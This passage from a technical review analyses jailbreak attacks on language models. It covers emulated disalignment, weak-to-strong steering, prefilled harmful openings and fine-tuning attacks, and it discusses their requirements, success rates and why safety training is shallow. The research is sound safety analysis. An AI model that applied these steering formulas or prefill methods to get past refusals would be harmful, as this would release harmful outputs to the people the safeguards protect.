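Training cut the harmful token's probability by a factor of 15 and the nonsense token's by a factor of 1,000. At low strength, the harmful token remains more likely because it starts out 300 times as likely as the nonsense token. At higher strengths, the nonsense token becomes more likely because training cut its probability by a larger factor.

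The peak falls at a different $\alpha$ for each pair of models. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for Llama 2 and 2.0 for Alpaca, and explain that Alpaca tolerates a higher strength because it already follows instructions. Another possible reason is that Alpaca and Beaver differ less from each other than the two Llama 2 models do, since both are instruction-tuned.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, explain why values of $\alpha$ are not comparable across model pairs. The formula changes the log-odds between any two tokens by $\alpha$ times the difference between their log-ratios. If training changed the model only a little, these log-ratios are small, so a larger $\alpha$ is needed to change the probabilities by the same amount.

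Reichherzer and colleagues applied the same reversal to Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, to measure rare mistakes in code rather than to obtain harmful answers. One version of the model had extra training in comparing two secret strings without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. In 2,000 attempts, neither this version nor the original typically wrote code with such a leak even once. When they reversed the extra training at $\alpha = 4.5$, fifteen times the strength that Zhou and colleagues used for Llama 2, 124 of 1,024 attempts contained the leak. The reversal therefore also works on a newer model and can make a very rare behaviour common.

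They then compared six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. The same $\alpha$ gave different failure rates for different versions, but when they plotted the failure rates against the KL divergence between the reversed model and the original one, the curves for all six roughly coincided. The KL divergence is thus a better guide to the reversal's effect than $\alpha$.

The same adjustment is needed when researchers exaggerate the effect of training instead of reversing it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses this method to bring out unwanted side effects. The researchers used a strength of 0.3 on fully fine-tuned models and 20 on a model that had completed only 5% of a training run. They advise scaling the strength to the size of the logit difference, and accept that a higher strength makes the text less coherent.

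### Whether stronger safety training backfires

The four model families differ in much besides safety, so comparing them can't show whether safer models are more dangerous to reverse. Zhou and colleagues' experiment comparing steering with real training provides better evidence. They fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in Anthropic's dataset, so that it could write either kind. From this base they trained seven aligned models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The seven models differed only in the training strength $1/\beta$.

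As safety training got stronger, the aligned models became safer and the reversed models became more harmful. This pattern failed to hold only at the strongest setting, where reversal also produced less harmful models than training directly for harm did.

The mathematics predicts the rise in harm. If training reaches its optimum, only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters, so doubling the strength of the safety training has the same effect on the reversed model as doubling $\alpha$.

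This also weakens the claim that safety training backfires, because the attacker chooses $\alpha$. An attacker with only a mildly aligned model can compensate by raising $\alpha$. In the three-token example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to about 1.55 with the less safe of the two aligned models brings the harmful share to 0.94, the same as the safer model gives at 0.5. In the ideal case, then, stronger safety training lets the attacker use a smaller $\alpha$ but does not make any worse outcome possible.

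Real models depart from the ideal both when safety training is weak and when it is very strong. A weakly trained model differs from its base in many accidental ways, and a large $\alpha$ would magnify these along with the safety signal, so stronger training probably gives the attacker a cleaner contrast between the two models. But very strong training makes the token-by-token approximation worse. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the backfiring effect over a wide range of training strengths, though it used one dataset, one training method and a reward model as the only judge.

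West and Aydin (2024) make a more general version of the argument in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion piece that doesn't discuss this attack. They argue that alignment teaches a model to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Once training has separated this distinction from everything else the model does, an adversary may be able to flip it and leave the rest intact. Their clearest illustration is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The more neatly alignment separates good states from bad ones, the more reliably such a vector moves the model from one to the other.

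West and Aydin offer sketches rather than measurements, but their condition helps explain the results of emulated disalignment. Llama 2 Chat differs from Llama 2 both in its safety and in whether it answers questions at all, so reversing the difference makes the model more harmful but also less able to hold a conversation. Alpaca and Beaver can both hold a conversation, so the difference between them should be closer to a pure contrast in safety, and this pair showed the largest increase in harm. However, Alpaca also had the highest $\alpha$, which could also explain the larger increase.

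There is some evidence of a related effect outside this kind of attack. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 across 30 open-weight models between how accurately a model recognised harmful requests and how often a particular jailbreak prompt succeeded against it.

The aligned model still refuses harmful requests in normal use, and emulated disalignment works only when an attacker has both the aligned model and the base model. The attack therefore doesn't imply that less safety training would make people safer.

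### How it differs from weak-to-strong jailbreaking

The two groups worked at the same time and arrived at closely related formulas. The formulas differ in which models the attacker needs and in the direction of the difference they use.

| | Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Large aligned model | Base model |
| Other models | Small aligned model and small unsafe model | Aligned version of the target |
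| Training by the attacker | Fine-tuning of the small unsafe model | None |
| Direction | Towards a model that complies | Away from a model that refuses |

Mathematically, emulated disalignment is a special case of the weak-to-strong formula. Suppose the attacker steers an aligned model with the difference between its own base version and itself, at a strength of $1 + \alpha$:

$$P^{\text{aligned}} \left(\frac{P^{\text{base}}}{P^{\text{aligned}}}\right)^{1+\alpha} = \frac{(P^{\text{base}})^{1+\alpha}}{(P^{\text{aligned}})^{\alpha}}$$

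At a strength of 1, the aligned model's probabilities cancel, leaving the base model. Strengths above 1 give emulated disalignment. The example at $\alpha = 0.5$ is therefore the same as weak-to-strong steering at a strength of 1.5, with the base model as the unsafe guide and a target of the same size. Zhao and colleagues also tested a base model as the guide, but they used a small one to steer a larger target, and it got past the refusals less than half of the time.

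The attack's effect depends on how the unsafe model in the contrast was produced. A guide fine-tuned on compliant answers should leave the large model's ability to answer mostly intact. Emulated disalignment uses no examples of compliance, only the difference between the base and aligned models. It therefore reverses all of alignment's changes together, including those that made the model coherent and useful. This is a likely reason why Zhou and colleagues needed a malicious prompt to direct the base model, and why they usually kept $\alpha$ well below 1.

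Emulated disalignment also normally uses two models of the same size with almost the same knowledge, so the reversal changes what the base model tends to write but gives it no new abilities.

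## What the attacks require

Both attacks combine several models' probabilities at every token. The attacker therefore needs access to those probabilities, models with compatible vocabularies, and enough hardware to run the models together. Emulated disalignment also requires a published base model. These conditions are easy to meet with open-weight models but hard with closed ones. Attackers who can meet them can often fine-tune the target instead, so the attacks add less to the overall threat than their success rates suggest.

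### Access to probabilities

Anyone who runs a downloaded model has all its next-token probabilities. In principle, a hosted model would be just as exposed to these attacks if its provider returned all these probabilities and let the user choose each token.

Hosted services return much less. According to *Create chat completion* in OpenAI's developer documentation, users can request log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the chosen token is not among those 20, its log-probability appears as −9999, a placeholder that can't be used to calculate ratios. Newer reasoning models may not support every setting. According to an error message quoted by a user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities at all.

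Google also sets a limit of 20 for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform, according to its launch announcement for the feature, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and never returns them. With recent Claude models, it also rejects temperatures below 1, so users have little control over how the model picks tokens.

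Providers have good reasons to return some probabilities. Dong suggests using them to send uncertain classifications to a human reviewer, to offer likely next words as someone types, and to check how well retrieved documents support an answer. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues see a trade-off between this transparency and the risk of misuse.

Researchers have studied attacks that use only partial access to a model's probabilities, but Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. both left closed models to future work. Emulated disalignment would also require the provider to offer the base model, with its probabilities, alongside the aligned one.

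### A shared vocabulary

The steering formula adds the models' scores for each token, so the models must have the same vocabulary in the same order. If the 500th token is "Sure" in one vocabulary and a comma in another, adding the two scores is meaningless.

Matching up tokens with the same spelling doesn't fully solve the problem, because two models may divide the same text differently. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "111+11=12". Llama 3 has a single token for "122", so its training text never contains the token "12" followed by the token "2". The model therefore won't continue the prompt with "2", even though that would complete the correct answer. A model that reads one character at a time can. The two models would therefore assign different probabilities to "2" even if both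 could do the arithmetic equally well.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives a similar example with OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, sixty times lower, because its training text always contained " world" as one token.

The paper's solution is to convert each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, which are the same for every model. The method finds all valid token sequences that could produce the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond it. It then groups these sequences by the byte that would come next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

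Suppose the text so far is "hypot" and only three token sequences fit, which spell "hypothesis", "hypothetical" and "hypotenuse". Suppose also that the model gives them probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The next byte is "h" in the first two and "e" in the third. Adding the probabilities for each byte and dividing by the total of 0.10 gives "h" a probability of 0.9 and "e" a probability of 0.1. A model that splits these words into different tokens can still produce probabilities for the same two bytes.

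The conversion is exact except for any probability the model assigns to invalid token sequences. It works with byte-pair encoding tokenizers, which most open-weight models use. In a test on English text, OLMo 2 1B scored 0.87 bits per character when predicting one character at a time, compared with 0.85 for the original model's token predictions (lower is better).

The researchers then used OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version to steer Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with a different vocabulary. All the tasks were harmless. These are the scores in percent:

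| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2: win rate on open-ended instructions | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K: maths word problems | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice knowledge questions | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The paper describes the steered model as consistently better than both of the others, but on AlpacaEval 2 it only equalled the small one. The maths and MMLU results are stronger evidence that the large model contributed. On maths, the steered model beat both by more than 20 points. Part of the gain on MMLU probably comes from giving answers in the expected form, since the base model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

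A difference in vocabulary therefore doesn't necessarily prevent steering. The experiment did not involve refusals, so it doesn't show how well either attack would work across vocabularies. Steering one byte at a time requires rescaling the probabilities at every byte, which adds to the error from choosing one token at a time. It is also slower, taking about 4.5 times as many steps to generate the English test text, which averaged about 4.5 characters per token.

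Phan and colleagues instead calculated the probability that one model would give to text split into tokens from another model's vocabulary. They developed the method for distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one's probabilities. The exact calculation is fast when the other model's vocabulary consists of the earliest tokens in the first model's, but it is slow when the vocabularies are unrelated, so they also provide an approximation.

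Attackers often don't need cross-vocabulary methods, because models of different sizes in one family commonly share a vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues always took the small pair from the same family as the target. Cross-vocabulary methods matter mainly when a large model has no small model in its family that could steer it.

### Computing cost

The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. On this basis, Zhao and colleagues estimate that two 7B guides add 20% to the computation needed to run a 70B target, and that two 1.3B guides add 3.7%. They also give 3.7% as the relative size of one 1.3B guide, but this is a mistake, since 1.3 billion is only about 1.9% of 70 billion.

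They call the extra cost negligible when the target is much larger than the guides. The same calculation for other combinations shows how much depends on that condition:

| Target | Models added | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 405B | Two 7B guides | 3.5% |
| 70B | Two 1.3B guides | 3.7% |
| 70B | Two 7B guides | 20% |
| 20B | Two 7B guides | 70% |
| 13B | Two 7B guides | 108% |
| 7B base model (emulated disalignment) | Its 7B aligned version | 100% |

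The guides more than doubled the computation for the 13B models, which made up most of the weak-to-strong targets. The percentage increase would also be higher for a mixture-of-experts target, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Parameter counts can understate the delay, especially if the models run one after another. In the reasoning experiment by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, the two 1.5B guides together had only about 9% as many parameters as the 32B target, but each token took about a third longer.

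The guides also take up memory, but memory is still where steering saves the most compared with full fine-tuning. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70B model needs 140 GB for its weights. Two 7B guides add 28 GB, while two 1.3B guides add about 5 GB. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, or roughly 1,120 GB for a 70B model, before counting intermediate results.

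Zhao and colleagues also estimate that fine-tuning takes about 100 backward passes, while their attack takes none. That comparison excludes training the small unsafe guide, which also requires backward passes, though these take much less compute on a 7B model than on a 70B one. An attacker can avoid this training by using a guide someone else has trained, or by using a base model as the guide, with a much lower success rate.

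### The release of base models

Many open-weight model families include both the base model and the aligned model that emulated disalignment needs. The experiments described so far used published base models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and developers were still releasing base models in 2025, including those for Qwen3 and OLMo 2 1B.

Zhou and colleagues argue that publishing a strong base model together with its aligned version creates a risk that developers did not intend. When Meta released Llama 2, it said that releasing models openly would benefit society on balance if done safely. Zhou and colleagues challenge this view because their attack uses the safety-trained version to produce harm. They add that the attack is easy to distribute because it is a formula and requires no training. They call on developers to reconsider open access even to models with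 safety training.

The paper's results suggest that most of the additional risk comes from the base model. With a malicious prompt, the Llama 2 base model's harmful rate was 19 points higher than that of Llama 2 Chat. Reversing the safety training added another 16 points. A developer worried about this attack therefore has a reason to withhold the base model, but that reason would exist even without the reversal. If a base model is already public, withholding the aligned version would prevent only the increase from the reversal, and it would deprive ordinary users of the safer model.

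Withholding the base model would also provide limited protection. Zhou and colleagues' attack worked with base and aligned models from different families that shared a vocabulary, so an attacker might be able to use a public base model from another family. The attacker would then be steering that model and would have only its knowledge to draw on. The aligned model would also still be vulnerable to fine-tuning and weak-to-strong jailbreaking, neither of which requires its base version.

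The main argument for publishing base models is their value to researchers. With both the base and aligned versions of a model, anyone can measure what post-training (the training after pretraining) changed, as Mitchell and colleagues did when they separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* adds that a published pair lets researchers try a post-training method on many other base models without training any of them. A base model is also a useful starting point for people training a model for their own purposes. None of this is possible with the aligned version alone, so a developer has to weigh these benefits against the harm people could do with a model that has no safety training.

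### What the attacks add to fine-tuning

Someone who can fine-tune the target gains little from weak-to-strong jailbreaking. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on three 13B models, fine-tuning the target succeeded on at least 93.7% of requests. A fine-tuned model runs by itself at its normal speed, whereas steering requires running extra models for every token.

The attack is most useful to people who can run a large model but cannot train it. This group is smaller than a comparison with full fine-tuning suggests, because training only a small set of added weights needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their attack with this lower-memory training on a 70B model, so it is unclear how many people could use steering but not fine-tuning.

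Steering can reuse one small guide on several targets. Zhao and colleagues used the same unsafe 7B model against Llama 2 13B and 70B, whereas fine-tuning would have required a separate training run for each. If a family's developer releases a new large model with the same vocabulary as the older ones, an attacker could try an existing guide on it immediately, although the guide's correction might suit the new model poorly.

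Emulated disalignment doesn't require the attacker to collect harmful examples or train a model. This is a modest advantage, because fine-tuning needs few examples and a base model given a malicious prompt already produces some harmful text without examples or training. The attack is more significant because it lets someone with no training experience make that text more harmful.

Both advantages shrink once someone shares a fine-tuned model. Lu and colleagues, for example, used guides whose refusals other people had already removed. If someone does the same to the large target and publishes the result, everyone else can download a model that answers harmful requests and won't need to steer or train anything.

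## How far into a response safety training changes the probabilities

Both attacks have an effect only where the two models they contrast give different probabilities. Several groups have measured these differences, and in most conventionally trained models they are largest in the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) called this pattern "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The evidence for the pattern is good, but researchers disagree about its cause, and the usual measurements can make safety training look shallower than it is.

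### Comparing two models on the same text

Researchers give two models the same prompt and partial response and compare their probabilities for the next token. They then add the next token from a fixed text to the response and repeat. If each model wrote its own response, the texts would soon differ, and a comparison at the fiftieth token would mostly reflect differences in the previous 49 tokens.

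In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.794 at the first token. Suppose the fixed text continues with "Sure" and two tokens could follow. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the base model gives them 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence at the second token is 0.007. A plot of these values would start high and drop almost to zero.

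When the text comes from the aligned model $P$ itself, the average sum of these values equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Each partial response counts in proportion to how often the aligned model would produce it. In the example, the aligned model writes "Sure" 10% of the time, so disagreements after "Sure" get a tenth of their full weight. If the model wrote "Sure" once in a thousand responses, even a large disagreement after it would hardly affect the total. To find out how the aligned model behaves after a harmful opening, researchers have to supply that opening themselves.

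### How few tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 varied instructions, always choosing the most probable token, and then checked how highly the base model ranked each chosen token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, on average 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The paper reports that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three for this pair and two others, though the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for this pair.

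The tokens outside the top three were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", which set the tone or structure of an answer or begin a refusal. Most words that carried information were also the base model's first choice. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, these included the breed's name and details of its weight and length. The two models' predictions also became more alike as the response went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked above fifth in the base model on average.

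Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mostly teaches a style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. As further evidence, they found that base models given a system prompt and three example answers matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B on the team's own benchmark.

However, comparing ranks can miss large differences in probability. A token can be the first choice of both models even if the aligned model gives it a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.40. With greedy decoding, both models would choose this token, but with random sampling, the base model would choose a different one 60% of the time.

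Changing few tokens is also not peculiar to alignment. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same test to a model trained for reasoning, once by fine-tuning on examples and once by reinforcement learning. The table compares the results with those for Llama 2, in percent of tokens:

| Training | Base model's first choice | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat training | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
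| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 95.1 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

The last figure for first choices matches what Ouyang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5, although that training made the model much better at maths. Changing a few tokens can therefore matter a lot, so it makes more sense to judge the depth of safety training by the position of the changed tokens than by their number.

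Alignment tends to change token probabilities most where the base model was undecided. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned OLMo models and found that they disagreed more often the less certain the base model was. The start of a response is one such place, because many openings are plausible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on maths problems changed few of Qwen3-8B's token distributions, and that the changes were concentrated near the end of the response as well as the beginning.

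### Divergence along harmful responses

Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between Llama 2 chat models and the unsafe 7B model that guided their attack. The divergence, averaged over 500 samples, was highest at the start of the response and fell as it continued. An adversarial prompt didn't change this pattern.

The safe and unsafe models shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens, and the overlap grew with the length of the response. Two random sets of ten from a vocabulary of 32,000 would almost never share any. But the overlap ignores order, so two models could share all ten tokens while one gives "Sorry" a much higher probability than "Sure" and the other does the opposite.

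The safe 13B model diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance to harmful requests. A simpler explanation is that the unsafe model was fine-tuned from the safe 7B model, so we would expect those two to be closer regardless of how well the 13B model resists harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and obtained harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed these answers, one token at a time, to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both families, the two versions' next-token probabilities diverged much more over the first few tokens than later.

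*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 in the early tokens to about 0.5 in the later ones.

"Shallow" is a relative term here. A divergence of 0.5 is well over half of that between the two models in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example. There are also far more later tokens. Five tokens at 1.8 add up to 9, and so do 18 tokens at 0.5, so in a long response the later tokens could account for most of the total. A higher divergence per token therefore doesn't establish Qi and colleagues' claim that most of the KL "budget" goes on the first few tokens.

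The decline also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a response in varying order instead of writing from left to right. *A2D* (2025) compared two aligned diffusion models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, with their base versions at each step. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and fell quickly, whichever order the models used. This suggests that the divergence depends on how much of the response already exists rather than on a token's position in the text.

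### When a response has already begun

Aligned models often refuse in nearly the same words. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings alone, the team forced base models to start their responses with them. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated as harmful, meaning that it gave them the highest score on a five-point scale.

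| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model's training data includes enough refusals that the model can continue one once it has started. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making the opening words of a refusal likely. If the first token of a harmful response becomes very unlikely, so does the whole response, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, stays the same.

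Those later probabilities matter when something other than the model writes the start of the response. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first tokens of the harmful answers and had it continue from there. The share of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and almost none came after the first 20.

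Even when forced to start with the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model produced fewer harmful responses than the base model did with no forced opening. Safety training may therefore still have had some effect that far into the response. The comparison is imperfect because the base model did not have to continue someone else's text.

Some newer models resist short harmful openings better but still comply after longer ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives examples in which 100 to 200 tokens of harmful text were enough to get past Claude's safety training.

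Fine-tuning attacks also change the probabilities of early tokens most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the same number that Zhao and colleagues used for their unsafe guide. The aligned model initially assigned much lower probabilities to the first few tokens of the harmful answers than to the rest, so those tokens produced the largest gradients. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The larger changes to early tokens probably explain why the unsafe guide differed most from the safe models at the start of a response.

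### Why training concentrates on the beginning

The simplest explanation is that models rarely encounter harmful openings during training. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers do not start to comply with a request and then refuse it. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own responses. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

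Preference data may also favour early tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi (a different Qi), Qiu and colleagues, found that the features distinguishing a preferred response from a rejected one are often concentrated near the beginning. A model trained on such pairs has less to learn from the rest of each response.

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to incomplete learning. They argue that training affects early tokens more because those tokens influence every later prediction, while later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the training signal. But a transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses the same weights at every position, so their explanation is incomplete without a reason why training those weights would produce such different results for early and later tokens.

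As evidence of incomplete learning, the paper counts "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words.

This evidence is hard to interpret. Training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, so even completely successful training would leave some tokens more likely under the base model. The counts also come from comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 model, so they may partly reflect differences between the two versions.

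A more precise explanation starts from what each token contributes to the harm. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions that decide whether a response will be harmful and has no effect beyond them. The proof splits the harm of a response into contributions from individual tokens. If $h$ is the harm of the finished response, a decomposition of this type assigns to token $t$ the amount by which it changes the expected harm:

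$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[h \mid x, y_{\le t}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid x, y_{<t}]$$

Suppose the expected harm is 0.95 after "Sure" and 0.05 after "Sorry". If the base model starts with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" otherwise, the expected harm before the first token is 0.68. Writing "Sure" raises it by 0.27, and writing "Sorry" lowers it by 0.63. If the response will almost certainly be harmful after "Sure" whichever word comes next, favoring one next word over another in training would barely reduce the expected harm.

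*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related mechanism that doesn't depend on a measure of harm. A base model tends to continue whatever kind of response it has begun. Once a refusal has started, the base model already predicts the rest well, so it has little left to learn from safety training.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training signal for a token's own logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model opens with "Sorry" 30% of the time, the signal for that token is 0.7. If it then gives the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.99, the signal for that word is only 0.01, seventy times weaker.

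Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- After some number of tokens, the base model gives every next token in the training responses, both refusals and harmful answers, a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.
- Training starts from the base model and consists of $K$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, using either fine-tuning on refusals or direct preference optimisation.
- The gradient of the loss never exceeds $G$, and two further constants limit how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. A number $\alpha$ combines these two constants.
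- The steps are small enough that

$$\eta K G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta} - \sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha}$$

Under these assumptions, the trained model's next-token distribution stays within $\delta$ of the base model's at every later position. The theorem assumes that training succeeds at the early positions and explains only why the distributions at later positions change little.

The left side of the inequality is the furthest that the weights can move. The theorem therefore covers only limited training, and it doesn't show that real safety training stays within the limit. The limit is higher when the base model is more confident. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 3.4 times as high when the base model gives later tokens a probability of 0.99 as when it gives them 0.5.

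The measured probabilities are closer to 0.5. Lyu and colleagues tested the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Because ordinary language usually allows several ways to continue, they describe this as support for a weaker version of their assumption. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the theorem gives little indication of how strong it is in real models.

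The lack of harmful openings in the training data and the tendency of a refusal to continue once begun are compatible explanations. Both predict that a model would learn more at later positions if its training included refusals that come after harmful text. Qi and colleagues tried this, and the divergence from the base model did rise at later positions, but the result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. The evidence from diffusion models helps a little more, because it fits better with the idea that a partly written response determines the rest than with an argument about left-to-right training.

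### What the curves can hide

The result depends on which text is used to compare the models. An aligned model's own refusals show how much training changed the probabilities to produce them, while harmful answers show whether training still steers the model away from harm after such an answer has begun. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after training on another model's reasoning. The average divergence between the two versions was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones, so a set of texts with more unsafe responses would make the training appear weaker. The paper takes the lower divergence as a sign that unsafe responses are behavior retained from the original model.

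Averaging over many prompts biases the curve towards the beginning, because later decisions come at different positions in different responses. Suppose each of 100 responses has one divergence of 2 at the first token and another of 2 within the next 100 tokens, at a different position in each response. The average is 2 at the first position and 0.02 at each later one. This makes safety training look extremely shallow, although each response has an equally large change later.

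*Sparse but Critical* partly avoids this by measuring position as a fraction of the response's length, which lines up the endings as well as the beginnings. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token from that of its position. It takes the average divergence for a token such as "Sorry" and subtracts the average for the positions where that token appears. The remainder shows whether divergence is unusually high for the token itself or only seems so because the token usually comes first.

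KL divergence also counts every difference, whether or not it concerns safety. *EOPSA* (2026) compared two versions of a model, a teacher and a student in safety training, and categorized the tokens on which they diverged strongly. Only 29.0% of these tokens were in safety-related categories, and they accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The rest came from function words and other differences that the paper treats as stylistic noise.

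The divergence also does not show which model is safer, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used a measure that shows whether a model favors compliance or refusal. At each token, they subtracted the average logit of words typical of refusals from the average logit of words typical of compliance. They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with three kinds of jailbreak.

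The average of this difference over the first five tokens ranked a successful attack above a failed one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the beginning of a response only partly predicts whether an attack succeeds. The balance between compliance and refusal also shifted differently in attacks with similar success rates, such as the same jailbreak on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%). The measure depends on fixed word lists and can't identify every refusal. It stayed on the side of compliance in about half of the failed attacks.

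Comparisons with a base model assume that the base model is unsafe, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three recent base models on 200 harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The aligned version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 100%. A small divergence between the two Qwen models could mean that both refuse, perhaps because the base model's training data already included examples of safe behaviour.

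Depth from the start of the response is only part of the problem, because a model can resist harmful text at the beginning and still follow it later, even after many tokens of refusal. Lyu and colleagues let a response begin as a refusal, then inserted a short piece of harmful text at a random point. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful responses more than 75% of the time. They also tested a version of Llama 2 trained to recover from harmful openings. It produced harmful responses after 9.0% of 50-token harmful openings, but after 22.3% of insertions of the same length.

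### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the output can come hundreds of tokens before the first token of the answer. Measuring only the answer may miss the tokens that determine whether the model complies. It can also miss harm in the reasoning itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SAVeR²* that a model may reveal harmful details while it reasons and then refuse in its answer.

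Studies differ on what point in a response determines whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the beginning of the reasoning strongly indicates whether the model will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little influence. This would be the same shallow pattern, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) located the failure at the end of the model's reasoning. It tracked the tendency to refuse with a score calculated from the model's internal state. In several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, the score stayed about as high as in well-aligned chat models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks where the reasoning ends. The two papers may be measuring different signals, but a curve that stopped after the first few tokens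 would miss this drop.

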